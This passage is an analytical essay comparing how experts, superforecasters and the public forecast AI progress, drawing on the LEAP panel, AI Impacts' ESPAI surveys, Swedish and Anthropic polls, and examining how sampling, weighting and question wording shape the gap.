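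The question's wording could explain the apparent inconsistency between this and the public's low forecast for working hours. An obstacle counts only if it slowed adoption relative to "popular expectations" in 2025. Someone who never expected fast adoption has less reason to predict that an obstacle will slow it below expectations.

In a similar question about seven weaknesses of AI systems, the researchers asked what share of panelists would still call each one serious in 2030. Experts' median forecasts ranged from 20% for poor long-term memory to 55% for limited metacognition (an AI system's ability to notice its own errors and keep learning). The public's medians varied less, as with the drug forecasts, and all fell between 25% and 35%. As a result, the public was more hopeful than experts about metacognition, robotics and coping with unfamiliar tasks, but slightly less hopeful about memory.

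### Electricity and the Millennium Prize

The published accounts differ on two more questions. The first is what share of American electricity will go to training and running AI systems. The median expert forecast 4% in 2027, 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040. The second is whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them when the panel answered. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

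According to Stanford HAI, the public expected AI to use more electricity in 2030 than the experts did, and thought the mathematical breakthrough was more likely. But Murphy and colleagues say the two groups made similar predictions on both questions at every date.

The overall tally suggests that Stanford HAI is at least partly right about the direction. Of the 14 forecasts on which the public expected more, four are about drugs, and rapid progress, the weaknesses of AI systems and the obstacles to adoption can account for at most one each. At least seven must therefore come from other questions. They are unlikely to come from questions like FrontierMath, driverless taxis and investment, where the public's medians are clearly lower. The remaining candidates are electricity and the Millennium Prize, which have 12 forecasts between them, and working hours and companions, where the public's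 dates are earlier. The differences may still be slight, so "similar" could be a fair description. With more than a thousand people in the public sample, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

On the Millennium Prize, any difference between the groups is also small compared with the disagreement among experts. A quarter of them gave AI a chance of 30% or less by 2040, and another quarter gave it 81% or more. Many experts with low forecasts for the early dates mentioned that the institute can't award the prize until at least two years after a solution is published. The question was about solving a problem, not receiving the prize money, but the same sort of reasoning kept experts' drug forecasts low for 2027. Knowing that an institution is slow can make experts more cautious than laypeople.

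Electricity use is an odd measure of AI progress. Several panelists with low forecasts expected chips and software to become more efficient, which would help AI. Others expected electric cars to raise total consumption and so shrink AI's share. A high forecast needn't reflect much confidence in what AI can do either, since someone who considers data centres wasteful might also expect them to use a huge amount of power.

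### Software tasks and other later questions

The widest gap in any of the later surveys is about software. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the longest tasks that a model can complete at least 80% of the time, with length counted in hours of a human expert's work. In April and May 2026, LEAP's researchers asked when a model would reach eight hours on this measure. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median date of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

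Yet the same three groups nearly agreed about the immediate future. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and their median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, the last of which a new model had already passed before the survey closed. All three groups therefore expected the length to double or more in about eight months. Going from there to eight hours takes only one or two further doublings, but the groups allowed very different amounts of time for them:

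| | Forecast for end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours | Implied time per doubling after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 1.7 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 3.2 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7.8 years |

(The last column assumes that each year means the end of that year. It also joins up two medians, which may belong to different people.)

All three groups' figures imply a slowdown after 2026, and the public's imply that progress will almost stop. Many people probably read "eight hours" as a full day's work by a professional and put it in the fairly distant future, without comparing it with their nearer-term forecast of three hours. Their answers are therefore unlikely to reflect a considered view about software engineering.

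The public's 2037 median is consistent with the 26% chance it gives to rapid progress, which would bring far more capable software engineers by 2030. Someone can give an event a one-in-four chance by 2030 and an even chance by 2037. On software, the public sees a slightly higher chance of a very early breakthrough than experts do, but its median date is much later.

Other differences in later surveys are much smaller. In November and December 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86 and the public 83. Respondents also forecast when at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The public's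 median was 2031, slightly earlier than 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters.

### Distant dates and high values

The gap between experts and the public generally widens with the time horizon. On FrontierMath, the experts' median was four points higher for 2025, 17 points higher for 2027 and 25 points higher for 2030. For driverless taxis, the gap grew from two points for 2027 to eight for 2030. Part of the widening is unavoidable, since forecasts that start from the same known figure have little room to differ after a few months. But Cliff's delta, which depends only on the order of the answers, also rises for driverless taxis, from 0.16 to 0.26, so the two groups' answers did overlap less for the later date.

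The gap also widens towards the high end of what each person considers possible. These are the medians of the low, central and high values:

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted working hours, 2030 | 9%, 18%, 28% | 6%, 10%, 14% |
| Driverless ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 8%, 20%, 35% | 5%, 12%, 20% |
| AI-discovered drug sales, 2040 | 10%, 25%, 43% | 10%, 15%, 23% |

For drugs, the typical expert and the typical member of the public give the same low value, but they differ on how much might happen if things go well. The experts see a one-in-four chance that AI-discovered drugs will bring in more than 43% of sales, while the public sees the same chance of more than 23%. The typical member of the public gives a narrower range on all three questions and seems fairly sure that AI will spread at a moderate pace, but people in the public sample disagree a lot with one another. Murphy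 and colleagues calculate that individuals' own uncertainty accounts for 37% of the total variation in the public's forecasts and 49% in the experts', and that disagreement between people accounts for the rest.

The public's forecasts are mostly lower than the experts', especially for distant dates and favourable outcomes. General scepticism about AI would explain this, but not why the public gives higher forecasts for rapid progress and early drug sales, or why it expects fewer obstacles. A habit of giving flat, middling answers would explain the public's answers about drugs and the weaknesses of AI systems rather well, but not why its FrontierMath forecast was already below the experts' for the end of 2025. That date was only months after the survey, and the experts expected a fairly modest rise from 19% to 31%.

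## The Expert Survey on Progress in AI and separate surveys of the public

LEAP's researchers asked experts and the public the same questions, whereas AI Impacts, which has run ESPAI since 2016, has surveyed only AI researchers. Comparing their views with the public's therefore requires a separate survey with its own wording, year and country, and the result varies greatly with the survey chosen. In a 2017 survey, laypeople expected human-level machines more than twenty years sooner than experts did. In a 2024 survey, most laypeople thought AI would never do every job as well as humans.

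### Four editions

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first edition of the survey, which 352 researchers answered. All had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2022, AI Impacts surveyed authors from the same two conferences and received 738 responses. In October 2023, it surveyed authors from six publication venues and received 2,778. Researchers from the four new venues had much the same opinions as the others.

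Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the 2022 and 2023 editions together. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their paper in October 2025, two years after the researchers had answered, so it is a record of opinion in the first year after ChatGPT. There is also a newer edition. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, and the full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with the words "sooner than we thought". (AI Impacts also calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be a slip, because its own 2023 edition was about three quarters larger.)

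No edition of ESPAI included the public, and the first three couldn't have used the Technological Richter Scale because Silver's book only came out in 2024. AI Impacts keeps the questions almost identical from year to year to track changes. ESPAI is therefore mostly about what machines will be able to do, and we can't tell from it how many researchers expect AI to rival electricity.

The survey's best-known question concerns high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A separate question concerns the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

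In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For the full automation of labour it gave 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. These are the dates for a 50% chance in the first three editions:

| Edition | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
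| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date when it could do every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The dates for 32 concrete tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, so the researchers had evidently not changed their minds much about what AI would do next. Forecasts of distant dates seem to be much less stable than forecasts of near ones, so it would be a mistake to treat the 48-year shift as precise.

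### Every task, or every occupation?

The last column of the table is a real puzzle. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. In terms of probability, for any given year,

P(every occupation) ≥ P(every task)

The researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, so they should have given at least a 50% chance for every occupation by then. Their forecast for occupations did not reach 50% until 2116. If anything, the wording of the occupations question should have led to an earlier date, because it only requires that suitable machines "could be built".

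AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher one of the two questions, so those asked about occupations were not a more sceptical group to begin with.

Respondents were told to leave adoption out of both answers, so slow uptake by companies and regulators should not explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, misreads the question when it describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction, which is easier to forget when the question is about surgeons and truck drivers than when it is about "tasks". If so, the gap partly reflects how carefully people read the question.

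Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the difference. They point out that only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This could explain a small part of the gap. Suppose a researcher gives machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047 if science is not disrupted, but also sees a 20% chance that a disaster halts research first. Her overall chance for 2047 would be 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and she would need a later date to reach 50%. To add 69 years this way, she would have to think such a disaster very likely this century.

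The questions asked just before the main one are a more promising explanation. Respondents who got the question about occupations first had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the very last to become automatable and estimate when that would happen. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question, while the other group had not been asked to think of the hardest task.

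Some evidence suggests that the hard cases matter this much. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and asked when AI could do different percentages of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI could do 90% of them in 25 years and 99% in 50 years, and so expected the last nine percentage points to take as long as the first 90. If researchers see it this way, any wording that draws attention to the last few jobs can add decades to their forecasts.

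Another result suggests that the earlier date is closer to what the researchers believe. Grace and colleagues asked them how much of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they started working in it, then extrapolated from that pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for the direct question about tasks and 93 for occupations. This is only weak support, because one field can reach human level long before all of them do.

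### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also asked its questions in two forms. It asked half the respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was within three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence depended on how the question was asked. Respondents asked for years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, in 2040, while those asked for probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers to both versions. If she thinks there is a 50% chance within 17 years, she should say slightly more than 50% for 20 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

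This complicates comparisons between surveys. LEAP asked for probabilities by a fixed year, 2040, and in ESPAI that form of question makes researchers look more cautious. A survey that asks the public *when* something will happen uses the other form. A pollster could therefore find that the public expects human-level machines 17 years sooner than researchers do, even if the two groups agree and only the questions differ.

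More choices come after the answers are in. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, known as a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers, and then averages everybody's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the results and stresses that both steps require judgement. It is easy to see why with three invented researchers:

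| Chance of high-level machine intelligence | Researcher A | Researcher B | Researcher C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 10% | 20% | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 20% | 35% | 95% | 50% | 35% |
| By 2060 | 30% | 50% | 99% | 60% | 50% |

The mean reaches 50% in 2050 and the median in 2060, though nobody has changed an answer.

The fitted gamma distributions always approach 100% eventually, which matters when comparing researchers with the public. A researcher who thinks machines will probably never do every task can give very late dates or very low probabilities, but the fitted curve still implies that the event is certain to happen someday.

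### The 85% who did not answer

Critics have worried more about who took part than about any of this. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded. When the survey's lead researcher posted the results online (Grace 2024, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*), a reader called lilly replied that researchers who aren't very concerned about AI risks may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

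In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics, Grace argues that 15% is a normal response rate. In a 2003 analysis, Hamilton found a median of 26% across 199 surveys but expected only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. More importantly, the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so researchers unconcerned about risk had no obvious reason to ignore it. AI Impacts also paid respondents $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people quit when the questions turned to human extinction.

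The best evidence in the reply comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so the figure can't be due only to people who were already deeply worried about AI.

This answers lilly well on extinction, but the FAQ has less information about dates, and the one clear bias it reports is in an unexpected direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than others did, so a full response would probably have made the 2047 date slightly earlier.

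AI Impacts acknowledges that experts' predictions are often inconsistent from one wording to another, and so varied that individual researchers must on average be fairly inaccurate. It defends publishing them because governments already rely on guesses about AI when they decide whether to regulate it, and the guesses of many well-informed people are better than unacknowledged ones. That seems right, but a bigger sample only makes the average answer to a particular question more precise, and doesn't resolve the 69-year gap between the answers to two questions that ought to have the same answer.

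### When laypeople expected it sooner

The claim that ordinary people expect human-level machines sooner than researchers rests mainly on two surveys from before ChatGPT.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh conducted one of these surveys in 2017. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that he questioned 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 people who had read an online article about Libratus, an AI system that beat professional poker players. The median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2065 among the AI authors, 2061 among the robotics experts and 2039 among the article's readers, 22 to 26 years earlier than the experts' dates. The readers were also less cautious than the experts in estimating how many occupations were at risk of automation.

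All three groups answered the same survey, so different wording can't explain the difference, but the choice of laypeople can. They had chosen to read about a machine winning at poker, so they were likely to be more interested in AI than the general public, and they had just read about one of its successes.

The other survey makes up for that weakness. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had both worked on the first edition of ESPAI, surveyed American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Their respondents also expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than researchers did. But the researchers' dates came from a separate survey, so differences in wording make the two groups' answers harder to compare.

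The term "high-level machine intelligence" has no fixed meaning. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey of AI researchers in late 2019, defines it as machines that can do "every or almost every task" that humans can do now. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents thought it would take 25 years longer to automate 99% of tasks than 90%, so forecasts could easily shift by a decade or more depending on how people interpret "almost every".

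The comparison also depends on when each survey was run. ESPAI's date for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, but then to 2047 in 2023. Researchers asked to name years in the 2023 survey gave 2040, while the readers of a poker article whom Walsh surveyed in 2017 had given 2039, so the experts may simply have caught up with them.

### When laypeople thought it would never happen

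In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) report very different results from Sweden. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in the summer and autumn of 2024, and 1,026 responded, online or on paper. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments, and only those who said yes had to say when.

| Development | Will happen | Within ten years |
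|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 83% | 57% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 41% | 28% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40% | 20% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 39% | 28% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 34% | 10% |
| AI doing all types of jobs as well as humans | 28% | 13% |

Of the Swedish respondents, 72% thought AI would never do all types of jobs as well as humans. Comparing this with the researchers' 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 probably exaggerates the Swedes' scepticism. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that their question is closer to ESPAI's question about occupations, for which the researchers' date was 2116, and that the wording of their own question may have made the Swedes more sceptical.

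Using that date changes the comparison. Some 13% of the Swedes expected AI to do all jobs by about 2034, while the researchers gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037. In the short run, the Swedish figure is, if anything, slightly higher. The researchers' figure overtakes it only later, because it keeps rising while the Swedish figure stops at 28%. The public therefore appears to expect human-level AI later than experts do if the comparison uses 2047, but earlier, at least for the next ten years, if it uses 2037.

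Neither comparison is really legitimate, because the Swedish figure is a share of people and the researchers' figure is an average probability. A Swede who thought there was a 30% chance of AI doing every job would most likely have answered that it would not happen. If everyone in Sweden thought and answered this way, the survey would show 0%, while ESPAI's method would show 30%.

The "never" answers are also hard to compare, because the Swedish survey offered an answer that amounted to "never" and Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey did not. Researchers in the latter could express that view only by typing in a very large number of years, such as 5,001, and 15 of the 164 (9%) did so for AI that could do 99% of human tasks. Swedish adults were eight times as likely to reject the idea of human-level AI. This may reflect a real difference in opinion, but more probably it arises because many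 people will choose "will not" when it is listed and very few will type in a huge number to say the same thing.

The table contains another hint that the question about jobs itself made people sceptical. More people expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34%) than expected machines that could do every job (28%), so at least one in twenty must have expected the former but not the latter. Those views don't strictly contradict each other, but the phrase "all types of jobs" prompts people to look for an exception, much as ESPAI did when it asked researchers to think of one of the last occupations to be automated.

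Sweden may not be typical either. Fors Connolly and colleagues chose it partly because Swedes adopt new technology early. Researchers' expectations vary with where they studied, and the public's may also vary by country.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

The largest recent comparison is from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of American adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

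PyTorchKR, a Korean developer community, gives more detail in its summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The researchers surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026, asking both groups mostly the same questions. The groups had similar views of what AI could do at the time but differed about the future. On average, employed adults thought AI would be able to do 28% of their working hours by 2030, while staff thought 75%.

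Here the public expects less from the technology itself, the opposite of what Walsh, Zhang and Dafoe found. Because both groups answered the same questionnaire, this is a better comparison than any that can be assembled from ESPAI. But the staff of one AI company are a poor stand-in for experts in general. Many are presumably not researchers, and they differ from the economists and policy specialists in LEAP. Answers to the question about working hours also depend on the respondent's job. A software engineer at Anthropic and a nurse could agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still give very different answers about their own work.

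(The research group Imagining the Digital Future also put identical questions to experts and the public in 2025, but these were about whether AI would be good or bad for human traits, not about how soon it would advance.)

### Sooner machines, smaller effects

Even if the older surveys were right and the public does expect human-level machines sooner than experts do, the public could still expect AI to matter less by 2040, as it does in LEAP. As with LEAP's rapid-progress scenario, people's overall forecast of AI's impact also depends on how much they expect from AI if the machines don't arrive.

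Suppose a layperson gives human-level machines a 40% chance of arriving by 2040. She gives AI a 70% chance of rivalling electricity's impact if they arrive and a 25% chance if they don't. An expert gives human-level machines only a 20% chance of arriving by 2040, but gives AI a 95% chance of rivalling electricity's impact if they do and a 55% chance if they don't.

Layperson: 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 43%

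Expert: 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 63%

These are LEAP's headline figures for 2025, and the layperson is twice as confident about human-level machines. She might think that laws, habits and employers will slow the machines' adoption, or she might expect them in 2039 and think a year is too short to transform a society. AI researchers also allow for a delay. In ESPAI, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty.

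Different invented numbers can produce the same total. A layperson who gave human-level machines a 10% chance, and put the other two chances at 70% and 40%, would also arrive at 43%. LEAP's total therefore doesn't establish whether the public is very impressed by the technology.

To tell these apart, a survey would have to ask the same people when human-level machines will arrive, and how much AI will have changed society if they do arrive and if they don't. Walsh's survey and Zhang and Dafoe's were conducted years before LEAP's, with different people. The closest we have to direct evidence is LEAP's question about rapid progress by 2030, on which the public's figure was only three points higher than the experts'.

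The newer surveys are hard to reconcile with this explanation. In Sweden, 28% expected AI to do every job and 41% expected mass unemployment. If laypeople generally expected powerful machines with modest effects, the first figure should have been higher than the second. Some of the difference must be due to the wording "all types of jobs", but AI doesn't need to do every job to put many people out of work, and many Swedes seem to have understood this. Fors Connolly and colleagues also grouped respondents by their pattern of answers about benefits and harms, and only 11% fell into a group sceptical of both.

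In the Anthropic survey, workers and staff who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found that the link was very similar in both groups. According to PyTorchKR, the researchers concluded that the two groups don't seem to have different theories of the labour market. The researchers also entered each person's answers into an economic model, which produced median US growth rates for 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that difference. Among adults who used AI at work, 26% said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of the staff.

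This evidence suggests that the American public in 2026 expects smaller effects from AI at least partly because it expects AI to be less capable. However, people may think about unemployment and growth differently from how they think about levels on Silver's scale.

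## Could sampling and question design produce the gap?

Experts and the public may disagree about AI less than LEAP's results suggest. The researchers could have recruited unusually enthusiastic experts or unusually doubtful members of the public. Careless answers could have distorted the averages, and the two groups could have understood the questions differently. Readers can check much of this against the published results.

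### Who took part

Murphy and colleagues listed about 4,000 candidate experts, but only 280 (7%) completed a survey, less than half of ESPAI's response rate. The completion rate was highest among policy researchers (11%) and lowest among people from industry (3.5%). Most of the panel's other experts presumably joined through recommendations. The researchers asked people they had invited to suggest two colleagues they would largely agree with and two they would largely disagree with, which was a sensible precaution against recruiting only people who agree with one another.

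The experts who answered were similar to the invitees in experience and academic standing. The top-cited computer scientists among them had 120,000 citations on average, compared with 148,000 for those on the invitation list. But 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees. Effective altruism is a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources, and many of its members worry about advanced AI. Murphy and colleagues defined these ties broadly, counting anyone who works on AI safety or whose employer has received funding from the movement. Employees of top AI labs made up only 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees.

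The expert sample has too many effective altruists, which might raise the experts' forecasts, since people who worry about very powerful AI tend to think it's possible. It also has too few AI lab employees, which might lower the forecasts.

### How the weights work

The researchers corrected for both with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Raking changes how much each person's answers count, one trait at a time, until the sample matches a set of targets.

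Suppose a panel has 100 experts and, as in the real panel, 28% have ties to effective altruism (EA) and 8% work at top labs. Suppose also that 4 people belong to both groups. Lowering the EA share to 14% means giving each person with EA ties a weight of 14/28 = 0.5 and everybody else a weight of 86/72 = 1.19. This also lowers the lab employees' share from 8% to 6.8%, because half of them have EA ties. Raising their share to 18% means multiplying their weights by 18/6.8 and shrinking everybody else's to keep the total at 100. That raises the EA share to 15.9%, so both steps have to be repeated.

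| | EA, top lab | EA, elsewhere | No EA, top lab | No EA, elsewhere | EA share | Lab share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 4 | 24 | 4 | 68 | 28% | 8% |
| Match EA | 2.0 | 12.0 | 4.8 | 81.2 | 14% | 6.8% |
| Match labs | 5.3 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 71.4 | 15.9% | 18% |
| Match EA again | 4.7 | 9.3 | 13.0 | 73.0 | 14% | 17.7% |
| Match labs again | 4.8 | 9.3 | 13.2 | 72.7 | 14.1% | 18% |

In this example, two rounds of adjustment are nearly enough. The real procedure also adjusts for experience, age, gender, continent and education, and gives the four fields equal weight. After adjustment, 12% of the panel had EA ties and 16% were lab employees, close to the targets.

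All this made very little difference to the forecasts. The typical change in a group's median was about zero for both experts and the public in each of the three surveys. The largest change was 0.38 of a standard deviation, among experts in the second survey.

Effective altruism can't account for the gap on the Technological Richter Scale in any case. People with EA ties carry 12% of the weight in the experts' average of 63%. Suppose every one of them had been certain that AI would reach Level 8. The remaining experts would then have averaged

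(63 − 12) ÷ 0.88 = 58%

which is still 15 points above the public.

Murphy and colleagues used unweighted answers to calculate Cliff's delta and to run the tests behind their tally of 68 forecasts, so people with EA ties count double in those results. The weights changed the medians very little, so the tally would probably look much the same if weighted.

### What weighting cannot repair

Raking can match every target and still get the combinations of traits wrong. In the example, no target sets how many of the lab employees have EA ties. A more demanding version, in Pew Research Center's *Appendix C* (2018), also matches pairs of traits, but LEAP's published targets for experts are all single traits. Weights can also magnify the views of a few people. The four invented lab employees without EA ties count as 13.2 people, or 3.3 each, so they would skew the average if their views were unusual.

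A more serious problem is that people with the same age, job and education may differ in their willingness to answer because of their views on AI. An economist who thinks AI is overrated may not want to spend 44 minutes a month forecasting it. Weighting can't correct for this, since the researchers don't know what the people who declined believe.

With a 7% response rate, differences between the experts who answered and those who didn't could in principle explain the whole gap. If the respondents averaged 63%, and everyone invited would have averaged the public's 43%, the non-respondents would have averaged about 41.5%. But that would make them more than 20 points more sceptical than colleagues with similar careers.

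Selective nonresponse among experts could have exaggerated the gap, but it can't explain why superforecasters also expected more impact than the public did, both in 2025 and in 2026. Murphy and colleagues recruited 60 of the 67 superforecasters they invited, and nobody had selected them for an interest in AI.

The public sample has a similar weakness. The researchers invited about 2,600 people from an online platform where volunteers take part in paid research. Weighting can make these volunteers match the country in age, income and party loyalty, but not in habits. For example, a retired builder who enjoys month-long forecasting studies on a computer probably isn't typical of retired builders.

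It's unclear which way this biases the results. Regular users of such a platform may be more comfortable with new technology than most Americans, in which case a random sample would have expected even less of AI. Or they may have learned from earlier forecasting studies that dramatic change is rare, which would make them more cautious than most Americans. The Anthropic survey found a gap in the same direction with a different sample, so the direction probably isn't specific to LEAP's volunteers.

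### Time and care

The median time per survey is 29 minutes for the public, 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters. These are minimums, because the timer stops whenever someone leaves the page, even to look something up. Each survey has five or six questions, so the typical member of the public spends roughly five minutes on each. One of those questions, on the general pace of progress, comes with about a thousand words of description.

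The superforecasters took twice as long to answer as the experts, but in 2025 their forecasts on the Technological Richter Scale fell between those of the experts and the public. If haste made people expect less of AI, the superforecasters should have expected the most.

Murphy and colleagues removed participants who averaged under 15 minutes per survey and wrote fewer than ten words per explanation. This excluded 35 members of the public (2.5%) and two experts. The rule is lenient, since someone who averaged eight minutes per survey but wrote a dozen words per explanation would have stayed in. The researchers required both criteria because some panelists finish quickly for good reasons, such as skipping questions on which they have inside information.

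They also had a better way to check whether carelessness mattered. In an earlier project, 832 members of the public had made 24 forecasts about the following few months, including how warm May 2025 would be in the United States compared with other years and the price of Meta's shares at the end of that month. The researchers ranked the 832 by accuracy, split them in half and compared the two halves' forecasts about AI.

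| Share of the 68 forecasts | Expects less progress | Expects more progress | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compared with experts | 71% | 21% | 9% |
| More accurate half of the public compared with the less accurate half | 28% | 22% | 50% |

The more accurate half of the public was, on balance, slightly less bullish. It should have been clearly more bullish if poor forecasters had been lowering the public's numbers.

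The two halves did differ on some questions. Less accurate people gave higher forecasts for driverless taxis, AI-discovered drugs, electricity use and the Millennium Prize Problems, while more accurate people gave higher forecasts for AI investment and the use of AI companions. Poor forecasters may therefore partly explain why the public forecast higher drug sales in 2027 than the experts did. But all these relationships are weak. The rank correlations between accuracy and forecasts run from −0.20 to 0.27, and even 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in people's rankings.

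The test has limits, because predicting the weather and share prices is quite different from predicting what AI will do to society by 2040. The less accurate half may also have been quite careful, since everyone in the comparison came from a group the researchers had picked for engagement. Just one of the 68 forecasts used the Technological Richter Scale, so the overall result is only indirect evidence about that question.

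### Could careless answers add up to the gap?

For the Technological Richter Scale there is a more direct check. Somebody with no opinion might divide 100% evenly among the six levels, giving each one 16.7%. Three of the six levels are at 8 or above, and two are at 9 or above:

Level 8 or higher: 3/6 = 50%

Level 9 or higher: 2/6 = 33%

People who put everything on one level chosen at random would, as a group, produce the same averages.

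Now suppose that the public really has the same beliefs as the experts, but that some share *r* of its members answered in this way. In 2025 the experts' averages were 63% and 32%, so the public's would be

Level 8 or higher: 50*r* + 63(1 − *r*) = 63 − 13*r*

Level 9 or higher: 33.3*r* + 32(1 − *r*) = 32 + 1.3*r*

As *r* rises from 0 to 1, the first figure falls from 63% to 50% and the second rises slightly, from 32% to 33%. The public's actual averages were 43% and 22%, both lower than this mixture can produce even if everyone had guessed.

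Random answers may in fact have made the gap look smaller than it is. If a fifth of the public had spread its answers evenly, the other four fifths would have had to average

(43 − 0.2 × 50) ÷ 0.8 = 41%

to produce the overall 43%. Much the same applies to the questions about quantities. Somebody who picks a random number between 0 and 100 for the percentage of working hours that AI will assist will usually pick one well above the experts' 18%, but the public's median was 10%.

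To produce the gap, a bias has to push answers *down* the scale. Carelessness could do this if it were lopsided. The list of levels started with Level 5, and some people may have filled in the first boxes and moved on. Suppose 32% of the public put nothing on Level 8 or above and the rest answered exactly like the experts:

Level 8 or higher: 0.68 × 63 = 43%

Level 9 or higher: 0.68 × 32 = 22%

That fits both headline figures. To match the public's average level of 7.18 as well, those 32% would need an average level of about 5.7, between windshield wipers and the VCR. Nearly a third of a panel chosen for its diligence is unlikely to have been that careless, especially as each person also had to explain the forecast in writing. It is quite possible, though, that a few people filled in the first boxes and many more sincerely expected little from AI. The published averages can't distinguish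 between these two explanations, but the individual answers could, since careless respondents would probably form a cluster with nearly everything on Level 5.

### Examples and starting figures

Answers would also be lower if respondents read the examples differently. An economist and a nurse could both expect AI to change most jobs and many people's daily lives by 2040, and still rate it differently. The economist, knowing that electricity took decades to raise productivity, might decide that AI will match it. The nurse might think of her hospital in a power cut, decide that nothing AI does will matter as much as electricity, and rate it level with social media, at Level 7.

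Suppose the public shares the experts' expectations, but some of its members read the scale more strictly and place every outcome one level lower. Those members would give Level 8 or higher only the 32% that experts give to Level 9 or higher. For the public's average forecast for Level 8 or higher to be 43%, about 65% of the public would have to read the scale this way. The public's average level would then be about 7.2, almost exactly the real figure. The fit is worse at higher levels. If experts' 2025 forecast for Level 10 was close to the 11% they gave in 2026, the public's figure for Level 9 or higher would be about 18% instead of 22%.

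If about two thirds of the public read this question more strictly than the experts did, that could produce most of the gap on it. But it can't explain why the public also expected fewer driverless taxi trips, fewer AI-assisted working hours and lower FrontierMath scores, because those questions didn't require anyone to decide what counts as being like electricity.

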